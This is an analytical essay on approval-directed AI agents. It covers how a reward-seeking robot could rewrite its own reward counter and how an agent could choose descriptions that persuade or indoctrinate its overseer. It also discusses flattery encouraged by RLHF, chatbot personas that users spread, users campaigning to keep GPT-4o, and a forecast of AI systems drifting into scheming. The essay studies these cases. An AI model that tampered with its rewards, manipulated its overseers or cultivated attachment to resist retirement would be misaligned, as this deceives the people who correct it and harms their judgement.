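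In the easy problem, a program computes the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point for each clean room in a ten-room house, but could rewrite the program that counts the points so that it always returns 1,000. A standard reinforcement learner predicts that it will receive 10 points for cleaning and 1,000 for rewriting the program, so it rewrites the program. Its designers could punish tampering, but they would have to anticipate every kind of tampering while the robot keeps getting smarter.

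The solution is to have the robot use its present, unedited program to score the futures it predicts. That program gives a score of 0 to a future where the counter reads 1,000 but no rooms are clean, so the robot has no reason to tamper. Demski calls this design an observation-utility agent.

The hard problem arises because nobody can write a program that computes how good a plan is for people. Designers have to define goodness through a person, for instance as how much Hugh likes the result, and an agent can change what Hugh likes. Let $R_\theta(a)$ be the rating Hugh gives action $a$ in state of mind $\theta$, where $\theta_0$ is his present state and $\theta_a$ is his state after the agent takes action $a$. An agent that plans for Hugh's eventual rating maximises $R_{\theta_a}(a)$, while an approval-directed agent maximises $R_{\theta_0}(a)$.

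Suppose Arthur can either do the week's accounts, which Hugh would rate 0.6 now or later, or spend the week persuading Hugh to join a sect whose members approve of everything their software does. Hugh would rate the conversion 0.05 today but 1 after converting. An agent that plans for the rating Hugh will eventually give converts him. An approval-directed agent does the accounts because, as in the robot example, it goes by how Hugh would rate each option now, before his judgement has been changed.

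Demski thinks approval-direction avoids the hard problem but creates two others. Designers have to trust a learned model of Hugh's evaluations, and the agent has to compete with systems that plan ahead. Another difficulty is that someone has to tell Hugh about an action before he can rate it.

### When the description does the persuading

Let $d_a$ be the description of action $a$, and let $\theta_0[d_a]$ be Hugh's state of mind once he has read it. The rule that designers can actually apply is then

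$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; R_{\theta_0[d_a]}(a)$$

Hugh has to read an action's description before he can judge the action. Reading it changes him from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0[d_a]$, which is usually harmless, since this is how he learns what Arthur proposes. But it also means that an action can be chosen because of how its description changes Hugh.

A reader of Christiano's original essay imagined an extreme case with unlimited computing power and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. For every possible action, the computer starts a copy of Hugh, gives him a detailed description of the action and lets him turn a dial to show his approval. Arthur takes the action with the highest reading. The reader thought this search would inevitably find a sequence of actions that brainwashed Hugh into approving.

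One reply was that the result depends on what the computer searches. If the copies rate single actions, the search can find only single actions that lead Hugh to approve. The reply added that the winning sequence would do its damage when a copy of Hugh read about it, not when Arthur carried it out. Another reply conceded that a long enough search will always find actions that Hugh misjudges, and said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates them.

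The point about damage is fairly reassuring if Arthur's action is to move a crate. If a strange description of that action hypnotises a simulated Hugh into approving it, the crate moves without anyone having sensibly judged whether it should. The point is not reassuring if the action is to send Hugh a message, because the description then has to contain the message, and whatever the message did to the simulated Hugh it will probably do to the real one. Reports, plans and advice are messages, and they make up much of what language models produce.

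A persuasive text also defeats the earlier check of showing the winning plan to the real Hugh. That check exposes the predictor's errors when Hugh rates the plan lower than predicted, but if the text persuades him, he confirms the high rating. A simulated Hugh starts afresh with each description, but if the real Hugh reads fifty proposals, the first may still influence him when he rates the last.

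Training makes it harder to target Hugh's unaltered judgement. Demski imagines teaching a system what a bridge is from examples that people have labelled. The system might instead learn that a bridge is whatever people labelled as a bridge in its training data. That idea fits the labels at least as well as the real concept does, and more labelled examples can't rule it out. Similarly, "what Hugh typed after reading the description" fits his recorded ratings at least as well as "what Hugh thinks with a clear head".

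Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling bridges. Hugh might similarly be asked whether a plan deserved approval in a story where another overseer approves it because of a false claim. He can answer without falling for the claim himself. But this works only for tricks that he or his engineers can describe, and Demski admits that getting a system to explain its learned ideas in human terms is a large problem in itself.

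Arthur could still influence the judgement of an imagined Hugh who thinks for longer. In an earlier essay, Demski considers an AI that has to do whatever an ideal society would choose after long deliberation. The society might simulate the real world to understand it better, and the simulation would include a copy of the AI. If the copy could break out and take over the deliberation, the AI would have an incentive to make the society want something easy to do. Christiano's imagined Hugh has AI helpers, so he might face the same problem if those helpers reason as Arthur does. Demski tentatively suggests that the AI should ignore any effect its choices have on its estimate of what it is supposed to want.

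### How far text moves people

These examples assume that text can substantially change a reader's judgement, and large experiments on political opinions give some idea of how much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed 19 language models to persuade people on 707 issues and measured agreement on a 100-point scale.

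Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.94 points more than its message did, or 41% more, so the message alone must have shifted opinion by about 7 points. An overseer who reads a short description of a plan is in a similar position to these participants.

One part of the study resembled Arthur's search. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had the system draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to change it most. This made open-source models about 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points for models that commercial developers had already trained heavily. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for selection to make much difference. Selecting text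 for its effect on a reader's judgement therefore works, but choosing among a dozen or so drafts produced only modest gains.

The next year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the position again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat.

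| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, though the coached debaters matched an AI that had to write at human length and speed.

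In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control chat, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading does little to protect an overseer who rates a plan immediately after reading about it, because Arthur gets the rating while the effect is strongest.

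This kind of persuasion is more worrying because participants in the 2026 experiments seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as did people who heard more accurate ones.

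The researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so these are correlations, and they used software to check the facts. But the 2025 study had a similar result. Its researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Persuasive AI can still be accurate, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But the audience's reaction doesn't show which kind of model it was talking to.

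These people were paid volunteers discussing politics with a stranger, not overseers, while Hugh might be an expert who knows he is judging a machine's proposal. The researchers also told the models to persuade, and nobody tells Arthur to. But if persuasive descriptions get higher ratings, choosing by rating will favour them even without that instruction.

Suppose Hugh would rate one plan 0.70 and a worse plan 0.62 from plain descriptions. A persuasive description that adds 0.13 to the worse plan's rating would raise it to 0.75, above the better plan's. The same increase would still leave a plan he'd otherwise rate 0.2 well below both. An effect of the size measured in these experiments could therefore change which of two closely rated plans is rated higher, without getting Hugh to approve something he finds appalling. However, these are average effects, and an agent that searches thousands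 of descriptions would look for exceptionally persuasive ones.

### Whose approval counts

If reading Arthur's output changes Hugh's judgement, designers have to decide which of Hugh's opinions Arthur should follow. They could use his opinion before Arthur influences him, his opinion afterwards, or the opinion he would have had if Arthur had never influenced him.

In one case, Arthur wants to close a factory's old well and shows Hugh a sound laboratory test that found solvent in the water. In another, Arthur wants Hugh to give the factory to a sect and spends a week indoctrinating him. Suppose Hugh would rate each proposal 0.2 before seeing the test or being indoctrinated and 0.9 afterwards, and would rate leaving things alone 0.5 throughout.

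| Whose rating counts | Closing the well | Giving the factory to the sect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh beforehand | Rejects a good plan | Rejects a bad plan |
| Hugh afterwards | Accepts a good plan | Accepts a bad plan |
| Hugh if Arthur had never influenced him | Rejects a good plan, unless he hears of the solvent elsewhere | Rejects a bad plan, unless someone else converts him |
| Both Hugh beforehand and Hugh afterwards | Rejects a good plan | Rejects a bad plan |

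None of these rules gets both cases right, and no rule that looks only at the ratings could, because the ratings are the same in both. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their own examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where changing the story behind a mathematical model, but not the mathematics, can make the same influence seem harmful or desirable.

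"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what an AI should maximise when a person's preferences can change. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100 but, once converted, rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and leaving him alone scores zero, the total is zero after two showings and positive after three. The AI therefore scores higher by converting him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him scores higher even when the AI plans a single step ahead.

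Using Bob's initial opinion has different problems. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he ever changes his mind. This rule also doesn't always prevent the AI from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable.

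The most cautious proposal from Carroll and colleagues allows the AI to influence a person only if every version of that person who could result would find the outcome at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it often prevents the AI from doing anything. They conclude that each of the eight definitions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They remain hopeful because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

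Christiano's rule is meant to use the opinion Hugh holds beforehand, but it also requires Hugh to understand the situation. He can't understand the well without learning about the solvent, and learning about it changes his opinion. Ordinary training on human ratings doesn't even aim to use the earlier opinion, because people rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the usual form of RLHF to maximising a person's final opinion. They say this form of RLHF can encourage a model to win raters over by any available means, including flattery.

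Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposes separating changes in what a person believes from changes in what they want. She models a user who changes her mind as a series of players in a game, one for each moment, each with her own beliefs and wishes. The AI then has an incentive to help the user learn more about what she wants, but to avoid changing her wishes. The AI gives her future opinions weight to the extent that she now expects them to be better informed.

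This handles the two proposals better. Hugh wants safe water both before and after he sees the test, which changes only his beliefs, while the sect changes what he wants. But a sect can also convert people through false beliefs, for example that its leader cures cancer. Kosoy's scheme then relies on Hugh's present views about what makes a belief more accurate. It protects him well if he trusts laboratory tests and distrusts miracle cures, but not if he takes a long list of confident claims as a sign of knowledge.

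Kosoy acknowledges that her guarantee fails if the user's beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model. The AI may still understand those beliefs well enough to exploit them, though not well enough to respect them. She therefore adds a second condition, that running the AI should never leave the user much worse off than some safe baseline, such as doing nothing. She also notes that the AI can't be certain that no rebuttal would change the user's answer, which makes the second condition hard to guarantee if the scheme depends on debate.

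### A messiah with good intentions

In April 2018, an alignment writer who posts as zhukeepa argued that there may be no natural line between helping Hugh learn and manipulating him. People often influence others subtly while honestly trying to help, and an AI could do the same, but an onlooker might call this manipulation.

The argument was about corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and helps them stay in control. In zhukeepa's comparison, a wise and charismatic messiah would seem corrigible to his followers. He listens to criticism, explains his plans, and helps his followers get what they want. He might also think they should all drink cyanide, and they might happily agree.

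In the accompanying story, a team builds a superintelligent AI that tries to act only in ways people would approve of. It ends the threat of war, cures diseases, and lets people move into a virtual world. People ask it to make that world wonderful, and within a few years they have all chosen to spend eternity in blissful meditation.

The last moral philosopher on Earth then notices that wild animals are suffering. The AI explains that the people in the virtual world would have cared about this if they had thought about it, but they never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of any interruption. It agrees that serving their values would mean disturbing them. But its makers built it to seek these people's approval, and they had approved of every step. *Reframing misaligned AGI's*, another essay from that period, draws a similar conclusion about AIs that learn from approval. It compares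 them to powerful friends who mean well but misunderstand and dismiss people's objections.

At first, zhukeepa also claimed that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. A critic objected that an approval-directed agent chooses actions that people approve of when they see them, not actions that will cause approval later. zhukeepa dropped the claim from the essay, but still held that maximising present approval leaves a huge number of other things undetermined, including what happens to the people who give it. Similarly, someone who has to keep an infant alive in the wilderness will shape the child in countless other ways, whether or not they mean to.

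The critic answered correctly that "take the action with the highest expected rating" leaves the agent no freedom, but this doesn't address the worry about what the action does to Hugh. Suppose Hugh always gives his highest rating to proposals that make life slightly more comfortable than he is used to, and he gets used to each change within a month. After ten years, Arthur has taken 120 steps, and the original Hugh might find the result horrifying. Arthur never planned beyond the current step, so a short planning horizon doesn't prevent this sort of drift, though it does prevent a deliberate campaign to change Hugh.

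A second objection was that the same story could describe human civilisation without AI, slowly gaining technology and losing interest in hard questions. The critic also asked why people with far more time and intelligence should decide worse than we would. For zhukeepa, the answer depends on whether human reflection is robust, meaning that people who keep thinking tend to correct their mistakes. If it is, pleasing people at each step probably leads to a good outcome, but zhukeepa doubts that it is, especially when a persuasive AI is part of the reflection.

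Another commenter thought corrigibility would still help a great deal, because a corrigible messiah who poisoned a few followers would stop when told to, unlike an incorrigible one. This works when the harm is visible and the survivors still object to it, but in the story the people who could give that order no longer want to. The same commenter suggested limiting the AI's abilities, keeping it to a narrow field, or having it choose actions less aggressively, as a quantilizer does. These suggestions persuaded zhukeepa, who replied that even an extraordinarily persuasive human might corrupt people's reasoning, that limiting an AI's power was more practical than it had seemed.

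Another example in the discussion shows how ordinary such influence could look. A user asks an AI to help him survive, and the AI converts him to a religion because a church will give him a support group. The overseer regards this as education and approves. The participant who gave the example was inclined to call it a failure of corrigibility. Another wasn't sure whether an AI that interferes with people's thinking but leaves their physical controls alone counts as corrigible, and wondered whether the concept was ill-defined. Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely or found a training method they believed would ensure it.

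### A judge whom nobody can talk to

If Arthur's words can change the real Hugh's judgement, perhaps Arthur should answer to a Hugh who never reads them. Byrnes gives an example of such a judge. Alex admires an honest mentor and won't lie to win praise, because the mentor he imagines would be appalled.

Alex's imagined mentor plays the same role as the cleaning robot's unedited program. He evaluates the plan as Alex understands it, including the intention to deceive, so Alex gains nothing by wording it attractively. Byrnes attributes this to a drive he calls "Approval Reward", which he thinks is part of the human brain's innate reward system. The drive depends on what Alex believes the mentor would think, so the mentor could be dead or fictional.

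Byrnes accepts that other motives can outweigh the imagined judge's disapproval. If the thought of the mentor's disgust counts for −5 and the money from the lie counts for +8, Alex lies. To make this mechanism reliable in an AI, an engineer would have to make the judge's disapproval outweigh anything the AI could gain, including in situations nobody has foreseen.

Wei Dai asked what would correct an imagined judge whose approval had drifted. He also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was driven mainly by the imagined approval of historical or fictional figures. He thought people in those fields mostly want the approval of living people. He suspected that some people improve the world partly because their intelligence is limited. If so, designers can't rely on the same limit to keep an AI safe, because someone will copy the design and remove the limit.

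Byrnes replied that he was offering only a case study. He needed only a few people who sometimes act on their self-image even when they are sure that the people they care about most will despise them for it. If brains can do this, he can try to work out how, and perhaps engineer something useful from it. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't answer Dai's question.

An obvious answer to Dai is to let the real Hugh correct the imagined one from time to time. Arthur could then learn that Hugh has changed his mind about the well after seeing the test. But if Arthur's own messages had converted Hugh to the sect, Arthur would also learn that Hugh now approves of it, and the imagined Hugh would start approving too. Another reader pointed out that an AI might take its standards from someone else. If many copies of an AI work together, each might come to seek the others' approval,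 and the group's values could drift without any human judge noticing.

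## Harmful ideas that spread from the overseer to other people

Hugh can approve an idea that doesn't harm him but harms many others, because he may pass it on to people who spread it further. Suppose Arthur writes him a short article claiming that a six-day water fast cures back pain. Hugh tries the fast and his back gets better, as bad backs usually do anyway, so he rates the article 0.95. But one in 500 people who try the fast becomes seriously ill. Hugh probably won't be that one, so he learns very little about the danger from his own experience. The total harm depends on how many people end up fasting, which his rating doesn't measure.

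### Memes and the comparison with viruses

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) proposed the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission or imitation. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. He argued that memes evolve much as genes do, because people copy some more than others. Attention is limited, so a meme that holds it leaves less for other memes.

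A meme can spread because of a quality that does no good to the people who copy it. Dawkins attributed the long survival of belief in God to its psychological appeal, such as the hope that the next world will put right the injustices of this one. He thought this appeal could explain the belief's spread whether or not it helped believers to survive. His colleague N. K. Humphrey compared planting a fertile meme in someone's mind to a virus using a cell to copy itself. A memetic virus is a meme that people adopt and pass on even though it harms them. The fast is a memetic virus if people who try it recommend it to their friends.

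Ideas change as people pass them on, whereas genes are copied almost perfectly. Dawkins admitted that this was a weak point in his comparison of the two, since he had changed another biologist's ideas while retelling them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2000) objects more generally, in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, that even a causal chain of nearly identical items doesn't prove that people inherited them from one another. For example, one person's yawn can set off a similar yawn in someone else, but the second person already knew how to yawn.

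Sperber (2011), in *Cultural Attractors*, thinks that ideas stay recognisable for a different reason. He says that people change an idea at almost every retelling, but that the changes tend to pull it towards particular forms. For example, a storyteller could end Little Red Riding Hood when the wolf eats the child, but most versions return to the happy ending.

If Sperber is right, the version that spreads may differ from the one Hugh approved. Suppose Arthur's article said that the fast "may help some people" and that a doctor should supervise it. Hugh's friends will probably hear that fasting cures back pain. *Memetic downside risks* (Aird, 2020) suggests that ideas tend to become simpler, more striking, more useful and more useful-looking as they spread, and simple, striking versions often lose their caveats. For example, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job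 in order to donate more) as one option that suited a minority of people. Many came to think it was the organisation's main advice, and some who might otherwise have been interested stayed away.

A weaker form of the virus comparison survives these criticisms. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) use "parasite" for certain systems of false belief that cultural evolution has shaped in ways that work against the believers, such as the belief in witchcraft in early modern Europe. They reject the view that all culture consists of selfish memes, and they don't call a belief a parasite merely because it is bad for people's biological fitness. Estimating how far a harmful idea will spread requires an even weaker assumption, that people who adopt the idea lead others to adopt something similar enough to do the same harm.

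### How far one approval can travel

For an idea to spread from Hugh, he has to read it, approve it, adopt it and pass it on. Arthur's rule depends only on the approval, but each step can happen without the next. Hugh may approve a villain's speech in a novel without adopting the villain's views, or take up fasting and never mention it.

Suppose each person who adopts the fast tells 20 others, and a fraction $p$ of them adopt it too. Each adopter then produces $R = 20p$ new adopters on average. If $R$ is below 1, the expected number of adopters, including the first, is

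$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R}$$

If 4% of listeners adopt the fast, $R$ is 0.8 and the chain ends after about five adopters on average. If 6% adopt it, $R$ is 1.2, so each round of adopters tends to be larger than the last. Growth then stops only when adopters run short of people who haven't heard about the fast.

Even at 6%, about two chains in three die out early because the first few adopters happen to persuade too few people. The remaining third grow very large. In a city of a million people, where adopters tell others at random and everybody decides the first time they hear the idea, one of these large chains reaches about 310,000 people and converts about 19,000 of them. If one fast in 500 causes a serious illness, about 38 people fall ill. At 4%, a chain causes an average of 0.01 serious illnesses.

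Hugh can't tell which of these ideas he is looking at, because each persuades fewer than one listener in ten and he is only one reader. Testing the article on 100 readers wouldn't be enough, because an idea that persuades 4% of people would still persuade six or more of the 100 about one time in five. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 readers. If the true rate is 6%, that test would persuade about 108 people, and unless they keep quiet, they will almost certainly start the outbreak the test was meant to predict.

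In real networks, typical adopters are also a poor guide to how far an idea spreads. If one adopter in 20 tells 400 people and the rest tell nobody, the average is still 20 people per adopter. Someone who followed a few ordinary adopters would see no spread, and might miss the one who told 400.

If Hugh's tastes resemble other people's, Arthur's way of choosing makes it more likely that the chosen idea will spread. Suppose Arthur has 100 drafts, and the share of listeners each would persuade averages 4%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An average draft would die out. If Hugh's ratings ranked the drafts exactly by how persuasive they were, the chosen draft would persuade about 6.5% of listeners and $R$ would be 1.3. Even if the correlation were 0.5, the chosen draft would persuade about 5.25% and $R$ would be 1.05. Arthur isn't trying to spread the idea, since it considers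 nothing that happens after Hugh's rating. But more appealing drafts both get higher ratings and spread further, so choosing by rating also favors drafts that spread.

A less contagious idea can do more harm if a popular chatbot spreads it. If the chatbot gives the article to a million users and 4% adopt the fast, 40,000 people are fasting before any of them has told a friend. If each of them starts a chain of five adopters, including themselves, the total reaches about 200,000, with about 400 serious illnesses. When one Hugh oversees many Arthurs, as Christiano hoped, a single mistake in Hugh's judgement can reach a million people at once.

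### What people choose to pass on

The fast spreads because it sounds useful, but strong feelings also help ideas spread. In *Emotional selection in memes* (2001), Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg found that people were more willing to pass on urban legends that were more disgusting. Legends with more disgusting details also appeared on more urban legend websites.

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral tracked about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that people were 70% more likely to share false stories than true ones. Removing automated accounts didn't change the conclusion. However, the study covers only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, and people can share a story without believing it.

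In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that true and false stories that had reached similar numbers of people spread in almost the same patterns. The simplest explanation is that false stories travel as true ones do but are somewhat more likely to be passed on. In the example of the fast, a 70% advantage would raise $R$ from 0.8 to 1.36, so a modest difference in individual behaviour could decide whether an idea dies out.

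### When reading is exposure

A conscientious Hugh might study each idea more closely before approving it, but this would backfire if people adopt ideas by studying them. Eric Neyman's *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* (January 2024) examines this problem for a future society that has a safe superintelligence and still has to decide what it values.

Neyman calls a value system viral for a person if considering it gives them more than a 50% chance of adopting it permanently. He calls it bad for them if it is at most 1% as good as the values they would reach by perfect reflection. A value system that is both viral and bad is a trap. People have to consider many value systems to find a good one while avoiding traps, but they seem unable to recognize a trap without considering it.

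Suppose someone considers value systems one at a time until they find a good one or a trap. If one in 100 is good and one in 1,000 is a trap, the chance of finding a good one first is $10/11$, or about 91%. If traps are as common as good value systems, the chance is 50%. Reading more slowly doesn't improve these odds, because a trap is by definition something that catches people who consider it. Neyman suggests ways of screening ideas before reading them, such as checking whether a simulated reader became convinced for good reasons.

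Neyman gives several reasons to expect viral value systems. A value system that forbade considering any other would be hard to leave, although he concedes that this works badly today because people don't follow their values perfectly. He cites the spread of Christianity and Islam as evidence that some value systems spread well, but acknowledges that missionaries often had power on their side. A superintelligent AI could also search for the most viral ideas by testing them on simulated people. Neyman expects good ideas to be somewhat more viral on average, but suspects that the relationship may reverse among the most viral ideas.

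Arthur would be especially likely to choose traps, because a search for the highest rating favours whatever converts Hugh most completely. But nobody has found a trap in Neyman's sense, an idea that permanently converts most of the people who consider it. The strong political persuasion that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured in 2026 had mostly faded five to ten months later. An idea can still spread widely without being a trap. The fast needed to persuade only 6% of listeners, and its adopters could have given it up as soon as they had told 20 friends. Neyman thinks that ideas too weak to count as traps could still do a lot of damage.

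### Why more approvers may not help

If Hugh is unreliable, Arthur's designers could ask nine overseers instead of one. Suppose each has a 20% chance of approving a harmful idea. If they judge independently, the chance that a majority approves it is about 2%. If the other eight follow the first, the chance is still 20%.

Keeping the reviewers apart removes only some of this influence. They may have heard the same idea from the same friends before the review began. They may also share a weakness, such as a liking for simple cures, and an AI that searches for ideas people will approve will find ones that exploit common weaknesses. Once an idea is circulating, the number of people who approve it partly reflects how far it has spread. A later reviewer who approves the idea because they take that number as evidence of quality raises the number that the next reviewer sees.

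The same thing can happen with sources. Jan Kulveit, who studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI, gives an example in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea that came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited her article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. An overseer who checked the recipe would have found two sources, the joke and the article, but the article existed only because of the joke.

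The pizza did little harm because few people want to eat glue. A false claim that sounds sensible could spread through the same loop without a journalist ridiculing it. If Arthur also learns from ratings by people who have already adopted an idea, it will predict more approval for that idea and offer it to more people.

### Chatbot characters and the people who post for them

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting long mystical texts on behalf of characters they said had awakened in their chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and traced most of these characters to GPT-4o. She calls them "Spiral Personas" because spirals are one of their most common themes.

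Lopez found that users often helped these characters multiply. Some posted "seeds", prompts designed to bring out a similar character in another person's chatbot. Others made "spores", files that describe a particular character so that users can restore it later or move it to another company's model. Users also founded forums for the characters and published manifestos, many explicitly intended to enter the training data of future models.

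This is the closest known case to a memetic virus produced by a chatbot. The user likes a text and posts it, which helps produce similar texts in other people's conversations. The non-profit CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of the characters started some kind of project, which is a lot given how much work this takes the user. It quotes one user's joke that people were serving as "copy and paste bots".

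Neither account shows how easily the characters spread. Lopez worked alone, without a systematic sample, and found few full transcripts, so she can't say what share of users met such a character or what share of those users spread it. For the same reasons, her list of the people most at risk, which includes heavy users of psychedelics and people interested in mysticism, is based on her impressions.

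The timing may also have another explanation, which is that many users met these characters through the same model rather than through one another. Lopez dates the boom to the start of April 2025, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March and before the flattering update that it withdrew later in April. She also believes that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to produce these characters unprompted. Both points suggest that the model was the common source. However, Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT and got the right sort of character about half the time, which suggests that shared prompts can spread the characters too. She judged the results herself, and nobody has measured how many new users each poster brings in.

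People also disagree about whether "parasitic" is the right word. Lopez thinks most of the characters harm their users, mainly by strengthening false beliefs, but says that many cases are benign and that psychosis is the exception. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users who believe the characters are sentient may see posting for them as humanitarian aid, which the commenter calls misguided altruism. That may describe the users' motives better, but altruism can also make people tireless at spreading a text. *Persona Parasitology* responds to the dispute by examining what the comparison with parasites predicts.

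### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o's users also campaigned to keep the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts that used the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, between August 2025 and March 2026.

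One explanation for the campaign against the model's retirement is that training it to please people had made users want to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The paper suggests that research on attachment supports seeing the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities.

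The posts support that explanation only in part. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal attachment to the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users said they had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and that OpenAI had removed it without warning. Someone who objects to losing a useful tool hasn't necessarily picked up a harmful idea. Wu also found both personal attachment and practical loss among users' reasons for objecting, along with doubts about whether the replacement was good enough.

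Both collections are good evidence of what campaigners wrote but poor evidence of how ideas spread, because they count posts and don't show who persuaded whom. Collecting posts by hashtag also selects people who already support the cause. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts, so it would be useful to check the sorting with another method.

These posts can be explained without assuming that GPT-4o planned to survive. Users would naturally ask their favourite chatbot to help them write a protest, and a chatbot inclined to agree with them would encourage it. Still, users' approval kept the model available for about six months after its maker first removed it. If companies keep the models that users fight for, they will tend to keep models that inspire such attachment, whether or not it is good for anyone.

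AI systems might also spread ideas among themselves without a user copying the text. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that a system with long-term memory could start out behaving well and become a consistent schemer as its memories change. This is a forecast from plausible premises, which is much weaker evidence than the posts about GPT-4o.

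### Whether harm to people still limits spread

Kulveit's main argument is about what would happen if ideas no longer needed people to carry them. In 1856, Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved.

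Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today. Kulveit compares this to a disease that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. He argues that ideologies that last tend to do their worst harm to outsiders, because an idea that destroys its believers usually disappears with them. But a disease that spreads mainly in one species can keep spreading even if it kills off another species it occasionally infects. If AI systems came to store, change and repeat ideas among themselves, harm to people might no longer stop an idea from spreading.

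In the fasting example, suppose an adopter normally tells 20 people over a year and 6% of them adopt the fast, so $R$ is 1.2. If a more dangerous version put every adopter in hospital after six months, each would tell only ten people, $R$ would fall to 0.6, and the idea would die out. But if each adopter's chatbot kept recommending the fast to others at the same rate during and after the hospital stay, $R$ would stay at 1.2.

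Kulveit thinks most such ideas are likelier to persuade people to devote large amounts of resources to spreading them through AI than to kill their believers directly. In his view, money, power or a vote protects people only while they keep their own preferences, since the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. The Spiral Personas resemble such self-spreading ideas on a small scale, but they still depend on users who are well enough to run forums and paste texts, which limits how much they can harm those users and keep spreading.

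One reader objected that more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. The same reader thought the argument implied that the world's culture should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, which it hasn't, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread. Another answered that ideas which don't need a group to spread have no particular tendency to harm it. That answer seems right, and it narrows Kulveit's claim. Losing the limit would allow very harmful ideas to spread, but something else would have to make them common.

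Another reader doubted that competition among ideas spread by AI systems would favour those that manipulate people. It might instead favour the ideas those systems are most likely to repeat, which could be strange and of no interest to humans. The same reader noted that toxic immortality elixirs remained popular in China for centuries. That example weakens the first half of Kulveit's argument, because people kept a deadly idea going without machines.

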